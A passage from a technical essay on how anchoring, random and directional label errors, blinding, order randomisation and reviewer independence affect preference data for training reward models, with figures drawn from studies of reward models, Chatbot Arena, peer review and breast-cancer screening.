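If p is 75%, swapping 10% of labels reduces A's share to 70% and its lead on the Bradley-Terry scale from 1.10 to 0.85. Swapping 30% reduces the share to 60% and the lead to 0.41. A stays ahead at any swap rate below 50%, so with unlimited data a reward model would lose no accuracy. The lead would halve at a swap rate of 23%, between the two rates Wu measured.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model improves very slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the language model is likely to produce, even if those scores rank every pair correctly. But they also note that developers commonly rescale rewards before training. Rescaling would undo a uniform shrinkage of the gaps between scores, so a smaller gap is not necessarily harmful.

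The changes in order are more worrying. At 10% corruption, 11.3% of test pairs changed order while accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Corruption probably didn't cause all of these changes, because two clean models trained from different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs. Still, the correlation between score and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption.

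Wu found that statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption by comparing the affected models with clean ones. A developer whose only labels are corrupted has no clean model to compare with.

Other experiments also suggest that random errors mainly increase the amount of data a reward model needs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels were wrong, and performance followed the same trend as with clean labels. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 data with 25% random labels remained competitive with one trained on the clean data.

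### Close calls

Wu also compared two ways of choosing which 30% of labels to swap. Swapping the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both architectures, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, swapping the small-gap pairs changed the order of 40% of test pairs, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random, while swapping the large-gap pairs changed 23%.

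This would make anchoring especially harmful if earlier rankings mostly reverse close calls, as the simple model of anchoring predicts. For human annotators, this pattern is still an inference from evidence about language-model judges. For example, irrelevant cues swayed typed decision models mainly when the models were unsure, and Wu's judges were more likely to accept a false statement about their choice when their preference was "weak". However, Wu counted a preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the human label, and a judge can disagree with a person while being quite sure.

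The result is also hard to explain. Wu suggests that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. In a Bradley-Terry fit, a label changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives the opposite choice. That probability is 50% for a tie and 5% for a correctly labelled pair with a score gap of 3, but 95% if that pair's label is reversed. Reversing the labels on clear pairs should therefore have a stronger effect than reversing them on close pairs, at least at the start of training. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on the size of the effect. Anchoring to an earlier ranking would also do less damage than this test, which reversed the label on every pair in the closest 30%, because the earlier ranking usually favours the right output in some of those pairs.

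### Choosing the best of 64 responses

In best-of-N, developers use a reward model without further training by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then used each reward model to choose from between 1 and 64 of them. Wu used the clean reward model's scores for the chosen responses as a stand-in for true quality.

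Choosing with the clean model improved this score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as corruption increased and was about zero at 50%. But the score every corrupted model gave its own choice kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

That rise would happen even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of eight. The test is a useful warning to teams that monitor quality through their own reward model, but rising scores are not specific to corrupted labels. Also, no person judged the chosen responses, and the clean model had learned from the same disputable dialogue labels.

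### Errors that share a direction

Random swaps shrink the differences between outputs, but a shared anchor can teach a reward model a general preference, such as one for long answers. (An earlier ranking unrelated to the text would spoil individual pairs but leave no general pattern to learn. Across a whole dataset, it would behave much like random error.)

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested both kinds of error on the same dialogue data. They flipped some labels at random and others according to response length, so that the data favoured shorter responses. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, along with Dr.DPO, a version designed for noisy labels, and their own method, GAPO. GAPO gives less weight to pairs whose ordering changes easily when the model's parameters shift slightly.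 The table shows accuracy on the test set:

| Method | No flips | 20% random | 20% by length | 40% random | 40% by length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 63.3% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 57.0% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 64.9% | 58.3% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

Dr.DPO did slightly better than ordinary DPO when 40% of labels were flipped at random, but worse than chance when the same share were flipped based on response length.

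Training can also amplify a shared bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, added signatures to responses and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured women's names by about 1.0 on the Bradley-Terry scale. An annotator with that bias chooses the response signed with a woman's name 73% of the time when the two responses are otherwise equal. The language model signed with women's names about half the time before DPO and 96% of the time afterwards.

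The amplification comes from the way these methods turn scores into behaviour. They maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, an extra score of c multiplies an output's odds by

$$e^{c/\beta}$$

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* calculates that a shared shift from 50% to 53% in annotators' choices adds about 0.12 to the score gap between two outputs. With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the favoured output over the other by about 3.3. If the two were equally likely before training, the favoured one would then appear 77% of the time. These figures describe the theoretical optimum, which actual training may not reach.

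Not every systematic error has such effects. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a consistent shift in graded labels, meant to imitate poorly calibrated annotators, and found almost no loss of performance. A shift in how people use the scale can change how strong their preferences look without changing which output they prefer, whereas an anchor that favours particular outputs can change the preferred output.

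Reward models in current use have directional biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links preferences for superficial features, such as length and structure, to imbalances in the training labels. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most near the top of a standard benchmark, and found length bias in all five. Several of the newer models penalised long answers even when the answers were correct, possibly because their developers had tried to remove a bias towards long answers.

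Fein and colleagues reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position by removing a simple pattern from a model's internal activity. They found that sycophancy and preferences for particular models' writing styles were too complex to fix this way. A reward model might learn to prefer one model's style if annotators had seen a ranking that favoured that model's answers, but nobody has traced such a bias to an earlier ranking.

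### What the robust methods assume

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that label noise in some public preference datasets is close to 50%. Many researchers have therefore developed training methods that tolerate wrong labels. *PORT* (2026) describes several, including softening the labels, filtering out suspicious pairs and giving outliers less weight.

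Robust DPO makes its assumption explicit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, in which L is the ordinary penalty for a label, L′ is the penalty if the label were reversed, and ε is the probability that any label is wrong:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this recovers the penalty that correct labels would have given, provided every label has the same chance of being wrong. The correction moves each observed share further from 50%. If 60% of people truly prefer A and random errors at ε = 0.1 reduce this to 58%, the correction restores the 60%. If an anchor has reduced it to 48%, the correction gives 47.5%, which is slightly further from the true 60%.

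*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance of a labeling error depend on the content of each pair. In the paper's simulation on a public dataset, features such as response length determined which labels flipped. At a flip rate of 40%, three earlier robust methods were right on 48% to 54% of test pairs, and Robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, which estimates a separate error probability for every pair, was right on 70.8%.

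The test favoured the method, which used length to predict flips that depended partly on length. Its theoretical guarantee also requires an accurate model of the errors. The method's features, such as the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference between them, are the same whichever response comes first. They can identify pairs that are hard to judge, but not which output an earlier ranking favoured.

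*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its noise model, randomly swapping the two outputs makes label errors symmetric even if they were more common in one direction. This works for a habit of choosing the left-hand output, but it would not remove an anchor, which favours the same output whichever side of the screen it is on.

No method can identify a fully shared bias from the labels alone. In the model that Ferrara and colleagues use, an annotator's log-odds for choosing a marked output over an unmarked one are

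$$r_{\text{marked}} - r_{\text{unmarked}} + \theta$$

where θ is the annotator's bias towards the mark. Raising the score of every marked output by 1 and lowering every annotator's θ by 1 leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The labels can therefore show that one annotator favours the mark more than another, but not whether the mark deserves some of that favour. If "ranked first earlier" were the mark, annotators might differ in how closely they followed the ranking, and the labels still couldn't show how much of their average agreement with it was justified.

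Methods that cover shared errors need information from outside the labels. Ferrara and colleagues' method requires the developer to name the suspect attribute, and it treats the original language model's behaviour as the neutral starting point. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift in the signature experiment. Applying it to anchoring would require a record of the ranking that annotators saw for each pair.

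*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted human labels to estimate and correct the errors of a cheaper labeller, such as a language model. The trusted labels must be unbiased. If the people who provided them had seen the cheaper labeller's choices first, their labels would agree too closely with those choices, and the method would underestimate the labeller's bias.

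*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) limits what a reward model can learn by basing its scores on a written rubric. This makes it harder for the model to learn a bias that depends on information outside the rubric, but the model may still learn one that the rubric's criteria can express.

### Testing against labels with the same anchor

The swaps did not affect Wu's test labels, so accuracy on them fell a little. But developers usually set aside part of their own dataset for testing, and if everyone who labelled it saw the same earlier ranking, the test labels contain the same error as the training labels.

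Take a pair on which 60% of people would prefer A, but 72% choose B after seeing an earlier ranking that strongly favoured B. These are the results for two reward models that rank the pair in opposite orders:

| Reward model | Agreement with anchored test labels | Agreement with fresh labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks A first | 28% | 60% |
| Ranks B first | 72% | 40% |

The anchored test set favours the wrong model by a wide margin, much as GPT-4 scored better against people who had seen its suggestions.

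Ferrara and colleagues measured a similar effect with 227 real annotators, many of whom favoured longer responses. DPO on their labels made a small language model's answers 96 tokens (roughly 70 words) longer on average. The model was also about 13 percentage points better at predicting the same annotators' unseen choices when the two responses differed substantially in length. This gap almost disappeared when the researchers corrected for length bias, which suggests that those pairs were not simply easier to predict. Part of the uncorrected model's success on an ordinary test set from the same annotators would therefore come from having learned their bias. Detecting the equivalent problem with anchoring would require test labels from people who never saw the earlier ranking.

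## Hiding the earlier ranking: blinding and judging before seeing

If annotators never see an earlier ranking, nobody has to remove its influence from their labels afterwards, which is often impossible. Blinding is free when the hidden information has nothing to do with the quality of the outputs. Usually it has at least a little to do with it, so the annotator gives something up:

| What the team hides | What the annotator loses |
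| --- | --- |
| The model's name | Knowledge of its habits, such as inventing references |
| Its leaderboard place | Very little, because the place is an average over other prompts |
| A machine's score | A warning about errors that are easy to miss |
| Colleagues' labels | Their arguments, and a sense of how others use the scale |
| The annotator's own earlier label | An easy way to stay consistent |

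A model that wins 60% of its comparisons still loses 40%, so its leaderboard rank is weak evidence about any one answer. The annotator's own earlier label is the hardest to hide because the annotator remembers it. The HelpSteer2-Preference team could have avoided this problem by having different people score and compare the outputs, but then two people would have had to read every pair.

### Anonymous comparison on Arena

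The best-known blind comparison of chatbots takes place on Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. University researchers started it in 2023, and it had collected over three million votes by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two models, which the platform picks and labels Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The platform shows the models' names only after the vote. Answers that mention a model's maker can reveal its identity, so the platform filters out conversations that contain the name of a model or company, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

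Arena hides the models' names and leaderboard places until after the vote. The answers are new, so there are no colleagues' labels to hide. But showing the names afterwards lets regular voters learn each model's style, so the blinding may weaken with practice. Some voters also have a reason to learn these styles. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue, which suggests how much developers care about the results.

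Blinding can't hide what voters remember of other models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain the increase. Voters seem to have become used to better AI.

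Their comparisons held steady in 2024, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner. This is reassuring for Bradley-Terry fits, which use only the comparisons. It is less reassuring for projects that also collect scores from 1 to 5, because a 3 from last year may not mean the same as a 3 from this year, even if every annotator was blind.

### Recognising a model by its style

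Programs can identify models from their answers alone. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, took pairs of answers to the same Arena prompt, one of them from a target model, and had several programs pick the target's answer. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Target model | Using the word count | Using which words occur | Trained detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 71% | 91% |
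| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 100% |

The detector did almost as well without the prompt, so it was recognising style rather than how well the answer fitted the question. Closely related models are harder to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier was right more than 90% of the time on nearly all pairs of different models, but at most 85.5% on pairs from one family.

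It is much less clear how often human voters can name the model. The closest evidence is about telling AI text from human text, and it conflicts. Nineteen annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) were right 87.6% of the time. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 participants could not reliably tell the difference in news articles, though those who reported more expertise did better. So professional annotators are probably better at recognising models than casual visitors to Arena.

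Recognizing a source matters only if it changes votes, and labels that name the source can change them. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people comparing unlabelled human and AI texts could not tell them apart. Correct labels raised the score of the human texts by 26% to 35%, and false human labels also raised the score of the AI texts. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose AI-written literary passages 13.7 percentage points more often under a false human label than under the true one. On the linear reading, this difference is an anchoring weight λ of about 0.14.

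If voters recognise the models in a share c of pairs, and a guess affects them as much as a printed name would, the weight that remains after blinding is

$$\lambda_{\text{blind}} = c\,\lambda$$

With λ = 0.14 and c = 0.25, the remaining effect is 0.035, so even imperfect blinding removes three-quarters of the original effect. But blinding works least well for the models with the most distinctive styles, which may also be the most famous.

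Hiding names from language-model judges may achieve very little. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers, including their own, to medical questions. All eight favoured their own answers when the names were hidden, and showing the names reduced this self-preference by only about 8% on average. The judges may have recognised their own writing, as *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) suggests they could, or they may like the style they were trained to produce, and hiding names would not prevent either.

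False names can still mislead some judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), an overall preference score for Claude's texts fell from 60% to 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. The newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested hardly reacted to famous names.

*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter protocol that also removes model-specific formatting and stylistic markers where possible. This makes sense when only correctness is being judged, but for general preference data it removes part of what people are judging, since a clear layout is one reason to prefer an answer.

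It is also hard to prove that recognition has biased a set of labels. *Style over Substance* (2026) found that which model wrote each of two descriptions, alone, predicted preference labels considerably better than the descriptions' lengths did. That could be favouritism, or some of the models could write better descriptions.

### Blinding to reputation in peer review

The best measurements of how seeing a name affects judgment come from peer review, where an author's reputation plays much the same role as a model's leaderboard rank.

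*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of quality and asked whether reviewers who saw the names favoured some papers over others of the same quality.

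A famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. If a paper had a 30% chance of a positive review, these effects would raise it to 41%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that this method can find a bias where none exists. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated only weakly (0.38), so their average is a poor measure of quality. If famous authors write better papers, some of the quality that the average misses will appear in a regression as an effect of fame. In simulations without any bias, the test could give a false positive half the time or more. Reviewers also bid for papers, and those who saw names bid more often for papers from top institutions. The multipliers are therefore uncertain, and the one for famous authors,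 which had the weakest statistical support of the three, could be largely an artefact.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided these problems by sending everyone the same paper. Its two authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it. In the main comparison the invitations named no author, and the manuscript then showed one of the two names or neither:

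| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Changing the author's name changed the share of reviewers who recommended rejection by 43 percentage points, a λ of 0.43 on the linear reading. Some of this effect may be reasonable, because a laureate's record is evidence about the quality of a paper that is hard to check. But reviewers also gave Smith's version higher marks for its organisation, figures and tables, which they could judge directly. The experiment used one paper with an extreme contrast between its authors, so 0.43 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect.

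Other invitations named an author, and this changed who accepted. People who agreed to review a paper by Inoua were milder than those who accepted an anonymous invitation. Their mildness partly offset the bias, enough that Inoua's results no longer differed significantly from those of the anonymous version. Annotators who can skip tasks might select themselves in the same way if the task list shows model names, so a team should hide the names there too.

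Blinding in peer review is imperfect but useful. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three software conferences to name an author if they thought they could identify one. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Language models may weaken this anonymity because they can recognize how an author tends to frame a problem. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) calls anonymity a "probabilistic safeguard", a description that also fits anonymous chatbot comparisons fairly well.

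At one of the three conferences, 7% of papers with no author guesses were accepted, compared with 22% of those with a correct guess and 25% of those with only wrong guesses. The real authors' fame can't explain the result for wrong guesses, so Le Goues and colleagues suspect that reviewers attribute work they like to people they have heard of. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, found something similar among 11,123 people who judged whether pictures were AI-generated. For all 50 pictures, people who chose one as their favourite were more likely to think that a human had made it. If an annotator prefers an answer and then guesses that it came from the top-ranked model, the preference may have caused the guess. Asking a separate group to identify the models would avoid this problem.

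### Answering first, then looking

A compromise is to have annotators record a judgment, then show them the earlier ranking or a machine's critique and let them revise, storing both answers. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants make a prediction, read the predictions and explanations of one or more AI systems, and then decide again.

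The first answer is independent of the advice on that item as long as the annotator can't go back and edit it. (After seeing a hundred of the machine's verdicts, an annotator may start to anticipate them, so some independence can still leak away over a long session.) The benefit may not show up in the accuracy of the labels themselves. Suppose an annotator and a machine each pick the better output 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. If the annotator sees the machine's verdict first, suppose they adopt it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. A third person, also right 70% of the time, judges blind and settles any remaining disagreements:

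| | Annotator answers first | Annotator sees the verdict first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator's labels that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Pairs on which annotator and machine agree | 58% | 79% |
| Agreed labels that are right | 84% | 75% |
| Final labels that are right | 78% | 74% |

Showing the verdict first doesn't change the annotator's accuracy, but it hides many of the disagreements that would have sent doubtful pairs to the third person. A team that checked only individual accuracy would conclude that the order made no difference.

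Experiments on the order of steps partly support this design. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants read background information and estimated a number, with an anchor shown either before or after the reading. Their estimates covered 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when the reading came first. Assuming they would have estimated correctly without an anchor, λ was 0.49 and 0.32. Reading first helped, but it was no substitute for committing to an answer before seeing the anchor, which neither group did.

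People may, however, anchor their second answer to their first. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 participants had given a different answer from an AI system. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, with the correctness of both answers held constant. If the least confident people switched 60% of the time, the most confident would switch about 15% of the time. The medical faculty who saw colleagues' scores after giving their own also adjusted their scores less than they should have.

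Everyone in that study answered before seeing the AI's answer, so it can't show whether committing first makes the *final* answer more accurate than seeing the advice immediately. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) assumes that anchoring occurs only when people see the recommendation first. In its model, combining independent judgments is more accurate on average than using either one alone, but this depends on how they are combined. In the example above, combining two equally accurate yes-or-no verdicts is no more accurate than using one unless someone breaks the ties.

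Tomkins and colleagues also showed the blind reviewers the authors' names after they had submitted their scores. These reviewers then made 41 score changes, not significantly different from the 32 made by reviewers who had known the names from the start. This suggests that reviewers who have committed to a judgment tend to keep it when the names are revealed. But the researchers checked how many scores changed, by how much, and whether they moved towards the average, and these checks could miss a shift in favour of famous authors.

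For a reward model meant to learn what people prefer, the annotator's first answer is the natural training label. The revised answer is more useful when the critique exposed a factual mistake that the annotator can verify. Training on every revised answer would lose the independence that collecting a first answer was meant to protect.

### The case for showing earlier judgments

Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge the main argument against blinding, which is that reviewers may judge a paper better if they know who wrote it. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* tested this with 530 conference submissions that went through both kinds of review. Ratings from reviewers who saw the names predicted later publication about as well as ratings from those who didn't. The names seem to have added little, although publication is an imperfect measure of quality and a famous name may also help a paper get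 published.

Seeing authors' names can make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that reviewers disagreed more when they could not see the names, and treats this as a loss of reliability. The added disagreement may be partly a gain, because reviewers who all rely on the same reputation will agree for that reason alone. The same study found that blinding reduced prestige bias only modestly, so its benefits and costs were both fairly small.

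Earlier judgments of the outputs can contain more information than a name, and whether to show them depends on what the label is for. If the team will combine several people's labels, it should hide the earlier judgment and add it once at the end, so that it isn't counted repeatedly. If one person must make a final decision about something that has a correct answer, such as whether a proof contains an error, it would be unreasonable to withhold a colleague's objection. Even then, showing the evidence is safer than showing the verdict. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, crowdworkers did best when they saw the evidence the AI had found but not its conclusion.

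Defenders of showing scores also point out that annotators need to learn what a 3 or a 5 means. New annotators do need this, and the drift on Arena shows that long projects do too. But scored examples from *other* prompts can teach the scale without revealing anything about the pair being judged. These examples can still pull annotators' scores towards the ones shown, so a team should choose examples that cover the whole range. Fixed reference pairs can also reveal drift without showing annotators any scores. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes on a model's own pairs fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

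In a conversation with several turns, annotators need to see the earlier outputs. An annotator who can't see that the assistant recommended a vegetarian recipe two turns ago can't tell that its new suggestion of chicken stock is a mistake. The team can still hide the record of which replies somebody preferred along the way. Giving the final comparison to a person who did not make those choices hides the record completely, but that person knows less about what the original user wanted. This is probably a good trade for factual or technical conversations. For personal advice or creative writing, the original user may be the only one who can judge the answer properly, in which case the team has to accept some anchoring to that user's earlier choices.

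## Randomised order, independent raters and statistical correction

Even when an earlier ranking is hidden, annotators can still favour the output on the left or score an average answer generously after five bad ones. Teams can counter these errors with methods such as randomising the order or collecting several independent labels, but few of these methods reduce the influence of a ranking that every annotator has already seen.

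### What a balanced order removes

Write d for output A's true lead over output B on the Bradley-Terry scale, and b for the extra log-odds that an output gains by appearing first. The log-odds that an annotator chooses A are then

$$d + b \ \text{ if A appears first}, \qquad d - b \ \text{ if A appears second}$$

If half the annotators see each order, a team can estimate the position bias, b, as half the difference between the two log-odds. Averaging the two log-odds removes the bias and gives d.

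This does nothing about an earlier ranking. With an anchoring weight of λ and an earlier gap of g, the expression (1 − λ)d + λg replaces d in both cases, and averaging leaves it untouched. The table uses d = 0.4, b = 0.3, g = −1.0 and λ = 0.4:

| | Choose A when it is first | Choose A when it is second | Estimate of b | Estimate of A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier ranking | 67% | 52% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
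| Everyone saw a ranking that favoured B | 53% | 39% | 0.30 | −0.16 |

In the second row the fit recovers b perfectly and still puts the wrong output ahead.

Balancing the order adds almost no cost for a team that already pays for four labels on each pair, since it can show each order to two people. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that balancing cancels only the direction of the bias, though some teams leave the bias term b out of the fit because they assume the whole bias cancels. Suppose an annotator chooses the first of two equally good outputs 90% of the time. If A's true lead is 0.4, this annotator chooses A 93% of the time when it comes first and 14% of the time when it comes second. The average is 53.6%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.15. For outputs of similar quality, pooling the two orders multiplies the lead by about 1 − D², where D is the share choosing the first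 of two equal outputs minus the share choosing the second. Here D is 0.8, so the factor is 0.36.

This matters a lot for language-model judges. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B saw the same responses in both orders, it chose the first one in more than 99% of its judgments. A fit without b ranked it 17th of 18 judges for sensitivity to quality, but that rank is a poor measure of whether it could tell good responses from bad ones. On another dataset, adding b moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 to first place, in agreement with human votes.

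The shrinkage is probably small for human annotators. Even if position bias caused the whole 5.1-point advantage of second responses in HelpSteer2-Preference, D² would be below 0.01. Wang and colleagues found only a slight position bias in the 40,476 comparisons of HelpSteer3-Preference. But these are averages. If half the annotators chose the first of two equal outputs 75% of the time, and the other half chose the second just as often, the overall bias would be zero and the fitted leads would still shrink by a quarter. A team can detect this only by estimating a separate b for each annotator.

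In some datasets, b cannot be separated from quality. Suppose a team always shows two older models' outputs on the left and two newer models' outputs on the right. Raising b by 1 and lowering both older models' scores by 1 leaves every predicted choice the same, so no amount of data collected this way can distinguish a higher b from better older models.

In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) show that the data identify b exactly when some chain of comparisons that returns to its starting point has a nonzero total. Each step in the chain counts as +1 if it goes from the item shown first to the item shown second, and −1 if it goes the other way. Showing a single pair in both orders creates such a chain.

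In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The researchers planned to correct for order from the start, so they randomised it, allowed ties and included a position term in the Bradley-Terry fit. For some HelpSteer2 models that read both responses at once, Wang and colleagues swapped the responses after annotation, which is a weaker substitute. Swapping discourages such a model from preferring one side, but it doesn't correct the label when an annotator chose the worse response because it came second.

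The usual objection to randomising is that it protects against bias only on average. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou point out that a voting procedure may have to be robust in every instance. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, make the same argument about competitions. They cite a finding that performing one place later raises a figure skater's percentile by 2% on average, so whoever skates first is at a disadvantage even if the draw was fair.

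In a training set, the average effect of order matters more than its effect on any one pair, because one pair has little influence. Individual labels are more vulnerable to order effects, because if three annotators each see a random order, there is a one-in-four chance that all three see the same one. Dividing the two orders as evenly as possible among the annotators avoids this and takes no more work than randomising.

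### Fresh labels or a review of old ones

Raters are independent only if the team assigns a pair of responses to each rater separately, keeps them from discussing it before they answer, and gives each one a blank form instead of someone's earlier label. Many teams save time by dropping the last condition and having a second person review the first person's label.

*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes an experiment by Buscemi and colleagues that compared two ways of copying data out of 30 clinical trials. Either two people extracted the data separately, or one person extracted them and another checked the result. Checking took 49 minutes less on average but left more errors, with a difference of 21.7%. (This is a risk difference according to the review's text, but one of its table legends defines the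 same abbreviation as a relative difference, which could be a much smaller effect.) The extra errors hardly changed the pooled results of six meta-analyses.

Breast cancer screening in England offers far more data, because two readers examine every mammogram and the software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 69.8% of the time when that opinion was hidden and 74.7% when it was visible. On the linear reading, λ was 0.16. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, second readers recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they could see that opinion.

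The influence matters because disagreements go to arbitration. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the first opinion was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible, so about one in seven disagreements never reached an arbitrator when the opinion was visible. Recalls were also slightly more accurate when opinions were hidden, as 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% when opinions were visible. But the screening centres and readers chose whether to hide opinions. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, even though they gave their opinions before the second reader did. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the centres rather than the blinding.

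Second judgments made independently of the first can also be wrong. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers among 99,013 screenings. Second readers, who had not seen the first opinion, found another 82 but recalled 612 more women to do so. Only 13% of these extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls. A second preference label that contradicts the first may also be wrong, so the team needs a third label or some other way to resolve the disagreement.

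The time a review saves depends heavily on the task. *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) reports that correcting a machine's draft cut labelling time by 78% when people labelled industrial images region by region. *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025) reports that labelling a case takes 55 minutes and verifying it takes 20. The saving was only 23% for ambiguous video clips in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025). It was small in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), where people labelled the roles that phrases play in sentences and fully accepted just 6.6% of the machine's suggestions.

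Preference comparisons probably belong near the bottom of this range, because most of the work is reading. If reading two answers takes four minutes and choosing takes 30 seconds, a reviewer who reads both answers properly can save at most 11% of the total time. A much larger saving would suggest that the reviewer isn't reading the answers.

Some studies have found that showing annotators draft labels does no harm, or even helps. *GiesKaNe* (2025) cites a 2014 study in which drafts that were at least 70% accurate made annotators 25–35% faster and 5–7% more accurate. It also cites Rehbein and colleagues (2012), who found that even incorrect drafts did not corrupt people's work, and Fort and Sagot (2010), who found better quality along with new biases. Berzak and colleagues, by contrast, got worse grammatical analyses when people started from a program's output. In most of these tasks, annotators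 can check a draft against written rules. They have no such rules for deciding which of two poems is better, so I don't expect the more reassuring results to carry over to preference labels.

Another option is to make approval take some effort. *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016) marked every word's label and required the reviewer to either delete the mark to approve the label or type an alternative after it. This makes careless approval harder, but the reviewer still sees the old label first, so anchoring remains possible.

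Filtering labels after they are collected can also undo the independence of the raters. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators worked separately, and their raw agreement was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Discarding outlying labels and the most disputed pairs raised agreement to 0.843. If three of four annotators had seen an earlier ranking, a filter like this would tend to discard the label from the one who had not.

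### Why more people with the same anchor add little

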